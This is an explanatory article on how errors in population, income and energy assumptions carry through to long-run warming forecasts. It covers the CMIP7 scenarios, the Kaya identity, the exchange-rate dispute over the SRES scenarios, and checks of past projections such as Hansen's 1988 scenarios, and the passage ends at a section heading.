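# Do long-run climate forecasts hold up when their economic and population assumptions are wrong?

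## How a forecast of warming in 2100 is put together

Long-run climate forecasts estimate how warm the Earth will be decades or a century from now, using two kinds of modelling. Demographers, economists and energy modellers work out possible future population, income and fuel use. Climate scientists then work out how the atmosphere, land and oceans would respond to the resulting emissions. Many of the forecasts in public use are based on the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling groups around the world run the same set of scenarios every six to seven years. The results feed into the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

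Nobody knows what the world's population or income will be in 2100, so the starting figures will be wrong by some amount. How much error this causes in the forecast depends partly on arithmetic and partly on how one interprets the forecast. Both are easier to see by following a single number.

*The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) gives a warming of 2.9 °C in 2100, relative to 1850–1900, under a scenario called Medium. In climate research, a scenario is an internally consistent description of how population, economy, energy use and emissions might develop, with no probability attached. Medium is one of seven scenarios that climate modellers are running for the seventh round of CMIP (CMIP7).

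### From people to emissions

The Medium scenario starts from one of five storylines about society, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), each with its own figures for population and GDP. It uses SSP2, the "middle-of-the-road" storyline, in which current trends broadly continue. In the 2024 update of SSP2, world population peaks at 10.1 billion around 2080 and falls to 9.9 billion by 2100. The version from about 2013 had a billion fewer people in 2100 but much the same total GDP, so GDP per person in 2100 is roughly a tenth lower in the update.

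An integrated assessment model, which represents the economy, energy and land use, then turns these figures into emissions. The model behind Medium is IMAGE, from the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency. Such models typically divide the world into a dozen or more regions and move forward in steps of about a decade, according to *The next generation of scenarios for climate change research and assessment*, a 2010 article by Moss, Edmonds and colleagues. In each region, demand for heating, transport, steel and food rises with population and income. The model meets that demand with a mix of coal, oil, gas, nuclear, wind and sun based on its cost assumptions and policies, and calculates CO2 emissions from the fuels burned.

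Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), who designed Medium, set out its policy rules in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. Climate policies in force in 2025 stay in force, governments add no new ones, and national pledges count only where a policy backs them. The designers also told the modelling teams to leave out climate damage, so heat neither lowers harvests nor slows growth in the scenario. One reason is that other researchers will use the same runs to estimate damage, and would otherwise count it twice. Medium's income figures therefore describe a world that warms by 2.9 °C without economic damage, which makes them counterfactual even if the other assumptions are right.

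At the end of this stage, the Medium scenario has net CO2 emissions of 34 billion tonnes in 2100 and 2,814 billion tonnes in total from 2024 to 2100.

The usual bookkeeping for this half of the chain is the Kaya identity, named after the Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya:

CO2 emissions = population × (GDP ÷ population) × (energy ÷ GDP) × (CO2 ÷ energy)

Everything on the right cancels except CO2, so the equation is true by definition, but it is useful because it separates the factors behind emissions. GDP over population is income per person, energy over GDP is energy intensity, and CO2 over energy is carbon intensity, which depends on the fuel mix. Because the four factors multiply, their growth rates approximately add. In *3.1. Introduction*, which opens the chapter on driving forces in its 2000 scenario report, the IPCC applied this to the period since the middle of the nineteenth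 century. Population grew by about 1% a year and income per person by 2%, while energy intensity fell by 1% and carbon intensity by 0.3%, so CO2 grew by 1.7% a year. For 1970 to 2004, the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) gives annual growth rates of 1.6% for population, 1.8% for income per person, −1.2% for energy intensity and −0.2% for carbon intensity, with CO2 growing 1.9% a year (the four rates sum to 2.0%; the difference is due to rounding).

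The Medium scenario assumes that CO2 emissions per person fall by almost a third by 2100 without any new climate policy. Today some 8.2 billion people emit around 40 billion tonnes a year, nearly five tonnes each. In 2100 the scenario has 9.9 billion people emitting 34 billion tonnes, about 3.4 tonnes each. Income per person rises in the meantime, so energy intensity and carbon intensity together have to fall by enough to offset that growth and still produce the cut.

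The identity is much more useful for calculating emissions than for explaining them. The IPCC warned that its four terms are neither fundamental driving forces nor generally independent of each other. For instance, birth rates depend on education and income, and the technical progress that makes people richer also changes how much energy they need. A world with a billion fewer people than in the Medium scenario would probably also have a different income per person and a different energy system. This makes it hard to say how much of a missed forecast was due to population alone.

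### From emissions to temperature

Land and ocean take up part of the CO2 that people emit, and the rest accumulates in the air. A carbon-cycle model calculates how much stays there. In earlier rounds of CMIP's scenario runs, every climate model received the same ready-made CO2 concentrations. For CMIP7, Van Vuuren and colleagues ask groups whose models contain a carbon cycle to start from CO2 emissions and have each model calculate its own concentration. The models can then differ in how much CO2 remains in the air as well as in how much warming it causes, so the results may well vary more. Concentrations of methane, nitrous oxide and the halocarbons are still set in advance.

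Higher greenhouse gas concentrations upset the Earth's energy balance, and radiative forcing measures by how much. The IPCC's glossary, *AR6 WGI Annex VII* (2021), defines it as the change in net radiation (downward minus upward), in watts per square metre, that results from a change in an external driver of climate. Extra CO2 raises the forcing, while sulphur pollution and volcanic aerosols lower it. Because these effects are measured in the same unit, they can be added into one figure that covers power stations, cattle, car exhausts and other sources. Many different combinations of sources would produce the same figure.

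The last step is to calculate temperature from forcing with a climate model. The most elaborate kind, the Earth system model, divides the atmosphere and oceans into thousands of grid cells and needs so much computing time that groups can run only a handful of scenarios. A simple climate model, often called an emulator, reproduces the global averages with far fewer equations and can run the same scenario hundreds of times. Hausfather's 2.9 °C is the median result from 841 versions of an emulator called FaIR, each with different settings. Nine in ten versions give between 2.2 and 3.9 °C. As a set, the versions match the sixth assessment's judgment of how sensitive the climate is, the warming observed so far and the heat that the oceans have absorbed. Earth system models may give somewhat different results; their first runs for CMIP7 took place in spring 2026.

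Two summary numbers describe the physical half of the chain. The transient climate response (TCR) is the warming at the moment when CO2 has doubled after rising 1% a year, which takes 70 years. It gives a rule of thumb for other cases:

warming ≈ TCR × (forcing ÷ forcing from doubled CO2)

A forcing 1.5 times that of doubled CO2 should cause warming 1.5 times the transient climate response (TCR), provided it builds up over a similar number of decades, because the oceans warm slowly. Dividing the warming in an old projection by its forcing, then multiplying by the forcing from doubled CO2, gives the projection's implied TCR. This can be compared with the real world's TCR even if the projection's emissions were badly wrong.

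The transient climate response to cumulative CO2 emissions (TCRE), or warming per tonne, relates emissions directly to temperature, without calculating forcing. It combines the TCR and the share of emitted CO2 that stays in the air. The IPCC glossary states it per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, which is equivalent to 3,664 billion tonnes of CO2. The sixth assessment's figure is about 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, so Medium's 2,814 billion tonnes add about 1.3 °C. The remaining 1.6 °C of the forecast is warming that had already happened by the end of 2023, plus whatever other gases and changes in air pollution contribute after that. Errors in assumptions about future population can't change the warming that has already happened, which is a good part of the total for 2100.

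### Where the scenarios come from

Medium belongs to the sixth generation of climate scenarios. The IPCC's first set, SA90, appeared in 1990 with one "business as usual" path and three paths with climate policy. IS92 followed in 1992 with six paths. The SRES scenarios, named after the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, came out in 2000 and added written storylines. Neither IS92 nor SRES included climate policy. The 2013 assessment used the four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), and the 2021 assessment used scenarios built on the SSPs. The CMIP7 set, which includes Medium, dates from 2026 and omits the very high emissions path that the previous two sets included.

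The RCPs changed the order of work. Until then, research went down the chain one discipline at a time, and Moss and colleagues describe the delays this caused for SRES. Work on the scenarios started in 1997 and took about three years. The IPCC could assess the first climate runs in 2001, but had to wait until 2007 for a fuller set and the impact studies based on them. By then a new generation of climate models had arrived, so the 2007 report had to combine new climate results with impact studies based on older climate results. The economic data at the top of the chain were nearly a decade out of date.

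Researchers instead started in the middle of the process, by fixing four paths of radiative forcing. They labelled these 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5, for the approximate forcing in watts per square metre, and for each chose one published emissions scenario out of the 324 they considered. Climate modellers could then begin at once, while other teams wrote new social and economic scenarios and worked out which forcing each led to. The pathways were called "representative" because each stood for many possible scenarios that led to the same forcing. A climate run built this way does not refer to any economic scenario, so it still shows what that much forcing would do even if the assumptions behind the chosen emissions prove wrong.

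Each of the four pathways came from a different model with its own assumptions about society, so Moss and colleagues cautioned that RCP8.5 could not be used as the "no climate policy" version of the other three.

The CMIP7 designers kept the principle, although most of their climate runs now start from CO2 emissions. Van Vuuren and colleagues call the storylines "illustrative" and expect later researchers to combine the climate results with many other social pathways. They also have some evidence that emissions depend only loosely on the storyline. When the modelling teams tried to build the High scenario, they got reasonably similar emissions from a world of rival, inward-looking nations (SSP3) and a world of rapid fossil-fuelled growth (SSP5).

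### Three ways to survive a wrong input

The 2.9 °C forecast contains three different claims, and some can be right even if others are wrong. If the world of 2100 has far fewer people than SSP2 assumes, or far richer ones, whether the forecast held up depends on which claim is being checked.

One is a conditional projection that the world will warm by about 2.9 °C if emissions follow the Medium scenario. The IPCC glossary uses "projection" in this sense, distinguishing it from a prediction because it depends on assumptions that "may or may not be realised". A wrong population figure cannot refute the projection, but wrong physics can, and so can the failure of some other condition. For example, the CMIP7 runs hold volcanic aerosols at their 1850–2021 average from 2033 onwards, so a series of large eruptions would make the projection an unfair comparison with observed warming even if the models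 had the effect of CO2 right.

Another claim is that the outcome will fall somewhere within the range of the scenario set. Hausfather puts median warming in 2100 at 1.6 to 3.3 °C across the seven CMIP7 scenarios. The claim can hold despite a mistake about population if emissions stay between the lowest and highest paths, or if a second mistake offsets the first. This is less impressive the wider the range is, since a wide enough range would include any outcome. It also matters whether the range includes uncertainty about the climate, because warming could exceed every scenario's median even if emissions stayed within the set. The High scenario has a median of 3.3 °C, but its 5–95% range goes up to 4.4 °C, and *Scenarios for CMIP7*, from the consortium of integrated assessment modellers (IAMC), notes that warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100.

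The hardest claim to get right is an unconditional forecast, such as "the world will be 2.9 °C warmer in 2100." It will be correct only if the assumptions about population, income, energy use, policy and physics are all about right, or if their errors cancel out.

Suppose people emit 2,000 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2024 and 2100, rather than the 2,814 billion in the Medium scenario, because the population is smaller or its energy is cleaner. The conditional projection would be unaffected. The range would also hold, because total emissions in the seven scenarios run from 310 to 3,820 billion tonnes. But the unconditional forecast would be too warm by nearly 0.4 °C.

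Scenario authors endorse the conditional projection and, more cautiously, the range. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* describes its scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts". Moss and colleagues wrote that the RCPs were meant to map a broad range of climate outcomes. Van Vuuren and colleagues aim to cover a wide and plausible range, but they decline to assign probabilities to any part of it and acknowledge that the future might lie outside it.

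Readers often treat a middle scenario as a forecast. A 1994 review for the IPCC recommended that climate modellers use the full range of IS92 emissions. The IPCC recorded in the same special report that numerous studies instead took one scenario, IS92a, as their reference case, often their only one, and called it "business-as-usual". Its CO2 path was central, and people took that to mean it was likely. The designers of the RCPs chose an even number of pathways partly so that none would be in the middle. The CMIP7 set no longer follows that precaution and includes a scenario named Medium, which is based on present policy. The warning that it "should not be considered as a 'most likely' scenario" is in the design paper, which few people who use the warming figure will read. Hausfather repeats the warning for a wider audience and adds that there is no reason to expect policies to stay as they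 are.

The uncertainty range makes the misreading easier because it looks like a forecast's margin of error. All 841 runs behind "2.9 °C, with a 5–95% range of 2.2 to 3.9" used the same emissions, so the range covers uncertainty about the climate but not about population, income, fuels or policy. It gives the odds for 2100 only if we assume that emissions will follow the Medium scenario.

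## How an error in population or growth carries through to temperature

If the world has more people in 2100 than the Medium scenario assumes, or richer ones, it will probably warm by more than 2.9 °C. Estimating how much more is easiest with the Kaya identity written in growth rates:

growth of CO2 ≈ growth of population + growth of income per person + growth of energy intensity + growth of carbon intensity

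An error in any of the four terms adds directly to the error in emissions growth, so half a point too much income growth does the same to emissions as half a point too little progress on energy intensity. Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues (2020), in *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth*, define the "growth error" of each factor as its projected growth rate minus the observed one. They use continuous growth rates, with which the sum above is exact. If a growth error of E percentage points a year lasts for t years, the forecast ends up wrong by a factor of

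e^(E × t ÷ 100)

An error of half a percentage point in annual growth compounds to 5% after ten years and 45% after 75. The IPCC's *Issues related to mitigation in the long-term context* (2007) gives a larger example. In the scenarios without climate policy that it reviews, energy intensity improves by 1% a year on average, and nine in ten scenarios lie between 0.5% and 1.9%. By 2100, energy use for the same GDP is more than four times as high at the slower of those two rates as at the faster one.

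### A worked example

If people emit 40 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, roughly today's rate, for 75 years, they will emit 3,000 billion tonnes. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, that adds 1.35 °C to the warming so far.

If income per person grows half a percentage point a year faster, while population, energy intensity and carbon intensity stay as they were, emissions in 2100 are 45% higher, at 58 billion tonnes a year. Because the excess takes decades to build up, cumulative emissions rise by only 21%, or 640 billion tonnes, which adds 0.29 °C of warming. Growth that is half a point slower would reduce warming by 0.22 °C. The two figures differ because compounding makes an overshoot grow faster than a shortfall.

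A population 10% larger in 2100 matters less. If the excess builds up evenly, it averages 5% over the period, which adds 150 billion tonnes of CO2 and 0.07 °C of warming. The 2024 update of SSP2 was a revision of about this size, adding a billion people to the 2100 population. The estimate of 0.07 °C is based on average emissions per person. It may be too high for CO2, because many of the extra people would probably live in countries with low emissions per person. But it leaves out the methane from growing more food.

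Uncertainty about the climate has a bigger effect than either error. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2021) gives a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, where "likely" means a chance of at least two in three. With no mistake at all in the socioeconomic inputs, 3,000 billion tonnes could therefore cause anything from 0.8 to 1.9 °C. For income growth alone to add as much warming as the top of that range does, it would have to exceed the forecast by about 0.85 points a year, every year until 2100. (The comparison looks different for earlier dates, since growth errors have had less time to build up.)

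### What makes the error smaller

In the example, an error of 45% in the final year's emissions became an error of 21% in total emissions and 10% in the temperature forecast (an extra 0.29 °C on about 2.9 °C). Manne, Richels and Edmonds found a similar pattern using a model of the economy and climate in *Market Exchange Rates Or Purchasing Power Parity* (2005). A different assumption about economic growth changed CO2 emissions in 2100 by 35%, the CO2 concentration by 15% and temperature by 10%, according to *Calculations for Rising Global Temperature Vary Significantly* (2005), published by Edmonds's employer, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory.

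Most of this damping happens because CO2 accumulates. The concentration in 2100 depends on all the CO2 people have emitted by then, including what they emitted before the forecast began and in its early decades, when the growth error was still small.

Forcing also rises with the logarithm of the CO2 concentration, so each doubling adds the same amount. Going from 700 to 800 parts per million adds about 40% less forcing than going from 400 to 500.

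The oceans cause a further delay. *Analytical insights into the transient climate response* (2026) uses the standard energy balance equation for this:

F − λ × ΔT = N

Here F is the forcing, ΔT the warming so far and λ the extra heat that the Earth loses to space for each degree of warming. N is the net heat the Earth is still gaining, nearly all of which goes into the oceans. While N is above zero, the forcing has not yet caused all of its eventual warming. An error that enters the forcing in the 2090s therefore has only part of its effect on temperature by 2100. More of the effect would appear by 2150, so the lag would reduce the error in a forecast for that year by less.

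*Exchange rates and climate change* (Tol, 2006) shows each of these effects in results from an integrated assessment model called FUND. It compares two scenarios whose CO2 emissions in 2100 differ by 40%. The CO2 concentrations are 871 and 712 parts per million, so the increase from a pre-industrial level of about 280 is 27% smaller in the low case. Because forcing depends on the logarithm of concentration, forcing from CO2 is 18% lower. Warming is only 10% lower, at 2.90 °C instead of 3.24 °C. The ocean lag and the warming from other gases probably explain most of the difference between 18% and 10%.

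The worked example's figure of 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes already includes the logarithm and the lag, so applying all of this damping to the example would count them twice. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) notes that warming is nearly proportional to total CO2 emissions, even though forcing is logarithmic. One reason is that land and oceans take up a smaller share of each extra tonne as CO2 builds up, which roughly offsets the weaker effect of each extra part per million. If projected total emissions are 21% too high, the projected future warming from CO2 is also about 21% too high.

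### What makes it larger

The half-point error in income growth compounded to a 45% error in the level of income after 75 years because it was in the same direction every year. Suppose the forecast instead misses by half a point in a typical year, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, with no connection between one year and the next. Most of the misses then cancel, and the typical error after 75 years is about 4%. A long-run forecast can therefore be wrong in many individual years and still be roughly right about the level of income, if its average growth rate is right. Forecasters may need decades to notice a wrong average, because half a point a year is small next to the normal year-to-year variation in growth.

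The effect on temperature also depends on when the error begins. If population were 10% above the forecast from the first year, warming would be 0.14 °C higher, twice the increase from an excess that builds up evenly. If the 10% excess began only in 2075, it would add less than 0.05 °C by 2100.

Errors in different factors can also reinforce or cancel one another. If each of the four Kaya factors has a growth error of a quarter of a percentage point a year, and all four errors raise emissions, the combined error is a full point a year. Emissions in 2100 are then more than double the forecast, and warming is 0.66 °C higher. If the four errors are unrelated, the typical combined error is half a point, which corresponds to 0.29 °C, as in the worked example. If two raise emissions and two lower them, the errors cancel and the temperature forecast is still right.

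The error in temperature therefore depends a good deal on how the errors in the separate factors are related, and these factors are not independent. In the worked example, income grew faster while energy intensity stayed on its old path. Economists argued for several years about whether that is a fair assumption, in a dispute over the SRES scenarios.

### The exchange-rate dispute

The SRES authors had reason to assume fast growth in poor countries, because an earlier review had criticised the IS92 scenarios for not closing much of the gap between rich and poor. In those scenarios, income per person in developing countries rose from 6% of the level in industrial countries to only 17–26% after a century (IPCC, 2000). Two of the four SRES storylines, A1 and B1, had poor countries catch up much further. In A1, income per person in developing Asia rises from 2–3% of the rich-country level in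 1990 to 66% in 2100, according to *Can the IPCC SRES Be Improved?* (McKibbin, Pearce and Stegman, 2004).

The starting ratio depends on how one converts currencies. The market exchange rate is the rate a traveller gets at the bank. A purchasing power parity (PPP) rate is based on what the same goods and services, such as a kilo of rice or a haircut, cost in each country. Many things are cheaper in poor countries, so people there look less poor at PPP rates than at market rates.

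In *The IPCC Emission Scenarios* (2003), Ian Castles, former head of Australia's national statistics office, and David Henderson, former chief economist of the OECD, objected that SRES had used market exchange rates. This made the initial income gap between rich and poor countries look too wide, so poor countries needed improbably high growth to close it. Castles and Henderson concluded that projected emissions growth was also too high. They thought the problem affected even the lowest-emission scenarios, which would mean that the SRES range did not reach low enough.

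Projected income growth depends heavily on the measure used. In *IPCC SRES Revisited*, a reply in the same journal, fifteen authors associated with SRES, including Nakicenovic and Grübler, report that Asian income per person in A1 rises 143.8-fold between 1990 and 2100 at market rates but 37.8-fold at PPP. They considered the PPP growth rate, 3.3% a year, in line with historical experience. The two measures differ by about 1.2 percentage points of growth a year for 110 years. If that difference were an ordinary growth error and nothing else changed, Asian emissions in 2100 would be almost four times too high.

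An error in GDP also changes energy intensity, because GDP is its denominator. Two researchers at Statistics Norway, Holtsmark and Alfsen (2004), explain this most clearly in *PPP-correction of the IPCC emission scenarios*. In the SRES scenarios, poor countries close two gaps with rich ones, one in income and one in emissions per dollar of GDP. Market exchange rates make both gaps look too wide. At market rates, people in OECD countries in 1990 were 20.7 times as rich as people elsewhere, and the other countries emitted 4.1 times as much CO2 per dollar of GDP. At PPP, the ratios were 8.1 and 1.6. Market rates therefore exaggerate how much poor countries need to grow to catch up, and to the same degree how much cleaner their production can become.

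The algebra is short. Take a rich and a poor region with equal populations. Let γ be the poor region's income in 2100 as a share of the rich region's, and ε its emissions per dollar relative to the rich region's. Then:

emissions of poor region = γ × ε × emissions of rich region

The equation contains no exchange rate, so if modelers choose γ and ε and then apply both to the same measure of GDP, emissions are the same whichever measure they use. Holtsmark and Alfsen tested this on a B1 scenario by keeping its ratios for 2100 but applying them to PPP incomes. World income per person in 2100 fell by almost half, but CO2 emissions did not change.

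This proof is about how someone built a scenario, and it depends on both gaps closing to the same ratios as before. Several groups tested the switch from market exchange rates to PPP in fuller models, where that condition may not hold. The table shows the effects they found.

| Test | Treatment of energy intensity | CO2 emissions in 2100 | Temperature in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtsmark and Alfsen | gap closes to the same ratio | no change | no change |
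| Manne and colleagues | efficiency gains tied to income growth | 7–15% lower | 5.0–5.6% lower |
| Tol, partial offset | halfway between no offset and full offset | 25% lower | 6% lower |
| McKibbin and colleagues | only the starting gap in productivity changes | 29% lower | not calculated |
| Tol, no offset | same path as before | 40% lower | 10% lower |

Tol also ran a case with a full offset, in which emissions were within 2% of the original. He chose the energy assumptions to produce that match, so the case provides little evidence about whether a full offset is realistic. His work is more useful for showing how much the offset affects temperature, which differs by about 0.3 °C in 2100 between no offset and a full one.

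McKibbin and colleagues obtained the result most favourable to Castles and Henderson. They found that measuring the initial income gaps between countries at market exchange rates, rather than at purchasing power parity, raised emissions by 21% in 2050 and 40% in 2100, over three times the effect that Manne and Richels had found in an earlier version of their study. Some of the increase came from rich countries, which sold more to fast-growing poor ones and earned more on their investments there. An excess that builds up to 40% would add roughly a quarter of a degree, by the arithmetic of the worked example. But McKibbin and colleagues warned against applying their percentages directly to SRES. Many of the SRES models took GDP as given and let technology drive emissions, so lower growth would not necessarily have meant lower emissions.

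Castles and Henderson seem to have been right about incomes, but their conclusion about emissions does not follow. The effect on temperature was small in most of these tests. The IPCC (2007) similarly judged that the choice of measure makes little difference to emissions if modellers apply it consistently.

Damping helps less when the forecast is used to plan policy, because an error that changes warming by a tenth can still determine whether a policy is needed. In Tol's original scenario, CO2 reaches 871 parts per million in 2100, so keeping it below 750 would take some effort. In his case with no offset, CO2 never reaches 750, so meeting the same target would cost nothing.

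### When errors can be expected to cancel

An error reliably cancels out when the same number appears twice in the calculation. If a modeller overstates GDP but has energy use right, energy per dollar comes out too low by the same factor, and the product of the two is still correct. This works only if the modeller is consistent. Quiggin (2006), in *Diewert on Quiggin, Castles and Henderson*, gave the example of a modeller who measures incomes at PPP but takes income elasticities (the percentage by which demand rises when income rises by 1%) from studies that used market rates. The resulting energy demand will be wrong, and nothing will offset the mistake. Tol thought the exchange rate would not matter if modellers treated each country separately, with its own data and without assuming that countries converge.

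The offset is less reliable when it depends on how economies behave. The SRES team argued that growth funds research and lets firms replace old equipment sooner, so slower growth would delay the adoption of clean technology. They said lower growth might even raise emissions, and *Emissions Scenarios*, a second reply by Grübler, Nakicenovic and colleagues, repeated this point. McKibbin and colleagues accepted that this can happen in some models. But in the fuller models in the table, lower growth reduced emissions every time, even where efficiency gains depended on growth. It therefore seems reasonable to expect a partial offset but not a complete one. In the worked example, if lower energy intensity offset half of the extra income growth, the added warming would fall from 0.29 to about 0.14 °C.

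The effects of changed assumptions sometimes cancel by coincidence. By 2007, demographers' central projections for 2100 were 1.4 to 2.0 billion people lower than the 10.4 billion in the SRES B2 scenarios. The few modelling teams that had adopted the lower projections still got much the same emissions as before. According to the IPCC, this was because they had also assumed faster economic growth, or more coal use because oil and gas had become expensive. The higher fuel prices were not a result of falling birth rates. By the arithmetic of the worked example, changing only the population would have lowered projected warming by about 0.1 °C.

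## Past climate projections checked against temperature: separating physics from assumptions

Climate modellers have published projections of global temperature since 1970, so the oldest can be checked against decades of observations. Each projection assumes a future path for greenhouse gases. If a projection was too warm, the modeller may have assumed too much greenhouse gas, made the climate too sensitive to it, or both. An accurate projection may contain two errors that offset each other. Comparing projected with observed temperatures is not enough to distinguish these cases.

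The fullest attempt to separate physics from assumptions is *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues. They searched for work from before the early 1990s that gave both a future temperature path and at least the CO2 concentrations behind it, and found 14 projections in 11 papers. They added the main projections from the IPCC's 1990, 1995 and 2001 reports, for a total of 17. They compared each projection with observed temperatures from its publication year to 2017, or to its own end date if that came sooner. The modellers could not have tuned their models to these temperatures, which had not yet been observed.

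### Warming over time and warming per unit of forcing

One of the study's two tests compares projected and observed warming in degrees per decade. A projection counts as consistent if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two trends includes zero. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent, three projected too little warming, and four projected too much, including two of the three scenarios that the NASA scientist James Hansen published in 1988.

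The other test allows for wrong forcing by comparing warming per unit of forcing, in the form of the implied TCR. Hausfather and colleagues fitted a line to each projection's temperature against its human-caused forcing, and took 3.7 watts per square metre as the forcing from doubled CO2:

implied TCR = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in human-caused forcing)

They did the same for the real world, pairing five temperature records with 1,000 estimates of how forcing had changed.

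On this test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent. Five that had failed on warming over time now passed, and one that had passed, a 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell, now failed because its implied TCR was too high. The other two failures were Hansen's lowest scenario, whose implied TCR was also too high, and a 1971 projection by Rasool and Schneider, whose implied TCR was too low.

The Rasool and Schneider case shows that a model can fail this test because of its physics. Gavin Schmidt, a NASA climate modeller and co-author of the study, explained the mistake in a blog post, *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (Gavin, 2019). The 1971 calculation left out the adjustment of the stratosphere and some of the sunlight that water vapour absorbs. Schneider identified the problem in 1975, and his new calculation with Thompson in 1981 was far more accurate.

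Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score. A perfect match scores 1, and a projection no better than assuming no warming scores 0. For a single trend, the score is roughly 1 minus the error as a fraction of the observed trend, so a score of 0.48 means an error of about half the observed trend. The table gives the scores for ten of the projections.

| Projection | Checked until | Skill, warming over time | Skill, warming per unit of forcing |
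|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 2000 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 2000 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 2000 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Broecker, 1975 | 2010 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Hansen, 1981, Scenario 1 | 2017 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | 2017 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 2017 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | 2017 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 2017 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
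| IPCC, 2001 | 2017 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Correcting for wrong forcing might be expected to raise skill, but average skill was 0.69 on both tests because the earlier and later projections changed in opposite directions. When the comparison switches to warming per unit of forcing, mean skill falls from 0.73 to 0.59 for the six projections from 1970 to 1975 and rises from 0.68 to 0.75 for the eleven from 1977 to 2001.

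Most early modellers counted only CO2, so their forcing was too low. Most also ignored the delay caused by the oceans and assumed that the air warms as soon as forcing rises, so their warming per unit of forcing was too high. The two errors roughly cancelled, which is how Mitchell got the temperature of 2000 almost exactly right. The errors might not have kept cancelling, so the good result for 2000 would have been a poor reason to trust the same model about 2100.

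The 14 passes are also not all independent. Three of the 17 projections come from one Hansen model, and Manabe's and Mitchell's 1970 projections used the same climate sensitivity, 2.3 °C. A pass also means only that the data could not rule out agreement, which is easy to achieve over a short period. For example, the IPCC's 2001 projection has 16 years of data, and its range for skill per unit of forcing runs from −0.13 to 0.98.

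Both tests use only the global average temperature, because few early models have other published results in usable form. A model could pass both tests and still predict rainfall in the wrong places.

### Hansen's Scenario B

Hansen presented his projections to the US Senate in June 1988. Scenario A was a deliberately high path, scenario C assumed drastic cuts and had almost constant forcing after 2000, and he called scenario B "perhaps the most plausible of the three". People who think climate models exaggerate usually cite scenario B, because it projected about 54% more warming between 1988 and 2017 than occurred.

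Its forcing also grew 27% faster than the mean estimate for the real world. Dividing one by the other gives what is left for the climate response and for noise:

1.54 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 1.21

Hansen's model warmed about 21% too much for each unit of forcing. That difference is within the error bars, and Hausfather and colleagues class the projection as consistent with observations on this test. Part of the difference arises because model temperatures are for air everywhere, while the observational records use water temperature over the oceans, which lowers the observed trend by about 7%. Adjusting for this reduces the excess warming to roughly 13%.

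Still, Hansen's model was probably somewhat too sensitive. Its equilibrium sensitivity, the warming from doubled CO2 after the oceans have fully adjusted, was 4.2 °C. Schmidt estimated in *30 years after Hansen's testimony* (2018) that about 3.6 °C would have matched observations better.

All three scenarios came from the same model, so ideally they would give the same implied TCR. The economist Ross McKitrick, a critic of the study, recalculated it with a different regression and got 1.5 °C for Scenario A, 1.9 °C for B and 2.4 °C for C. This ordering makes physical sense because the oceans warm slowly. In A, forcing rises so fast that ocean warming lags behind it. In C, forcing stops rising after 2000 but the oceans keep warming, so the later warming has almost no new forcing to match it. Dividing warming by forcing works when forcing grows steadily at roughly the real rate, and Scenario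 C fails the test largely because its forcing doesn't grow that way.

The total error is easy to measure, but its division into physics and assumptions is much less certain, partly because it also depends on the estimate of the actual forcing. Skeptical Science's *What do we learn from James Hansen's 1988 prediction?* used a different forcing series, by Skeie and others, and put Scenario B's excess at about 16%. Combined with the 54%, that would leave a factor of 1.33 for the climate response, although the series covers fewer years.

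### Three links, three errors

Even a well-measured forcing error mixes several things. A forecast that starts from population and income reaches temperature through three links: from the socioeconomic inputs to emissions, from emissions to forcing, and from forcing to warming. In ratios of projected to observed values,

warming ratio = emissions ratio × (forcing per unit of emissions) ratio × (warming per unit of forcing) ratio

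This is true by definition, like the Kaya identity, and it suggests a procedure:

1. Divide the warming ratio by the forcing ratio. The result is the error in the climate response, plus noise from natural variability.
2. Take the projection's own carbon-cycle and chemistry calculations and run them again with the emissions that actually occurred. Whatever forcing error remains belongs to the link between emissions and forcing.
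3. The part of the forcing error that disappeared came from emissions. For CO2 from energy, the Kaya identity can divide it further among its four factors.

Gases other than CO2 need the same treatment one at a time, with each converted to forcing before adding them up.

People who blame "the scenario" for a bad forecast most often go wrong at the middle link, the step from emissions to concentration. Suppose a modeller has emissions exactly right but assumes that half of each tonne of CO2 stays in the air, when the true share is 45%. The projected concentration then rises 11% too fast, even though the assumptions about population, the economy and fuel were correct.

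Hansen's Scenario B shows that economic assumptions may account for little of a forcing error. Its CO2 path was quite good, according to Gavin Schmidt. Its excess forcing almost equals its overestimate of forcing from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), heat-trapping, ozone-destroying gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Hansen's group designed the scenarios in 1983, before governments signed the Montreal Protocol to phase CFCs out. Skeptical Science's *Hansen 1988 Update* found that CFCs added almost no forcing between 1988 and 2010. This was an error about policy rather than physics, but better population or GDP figures would not have prevented it.

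Hansen's paths for methane and nitrous oxide were also too high. Some of the methane error came from measurement, as scientists have lowered their estimates of the global concentration since the 1980s. These overestimates added little error to the total because the model left out other human influences, and that omission happened to offset them.

Hansen's projections can't be checked for errors in population or income assumptions, because the model's inputs were amounts of greenhouse gas. The same is true of many early projections, which limits what we can learn from them about wrong economic assumptions. They test the step from greenhouse gases to temperature well, but they hardly test the step from population and income to emissions.

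### The IPCC's forecast of 1990

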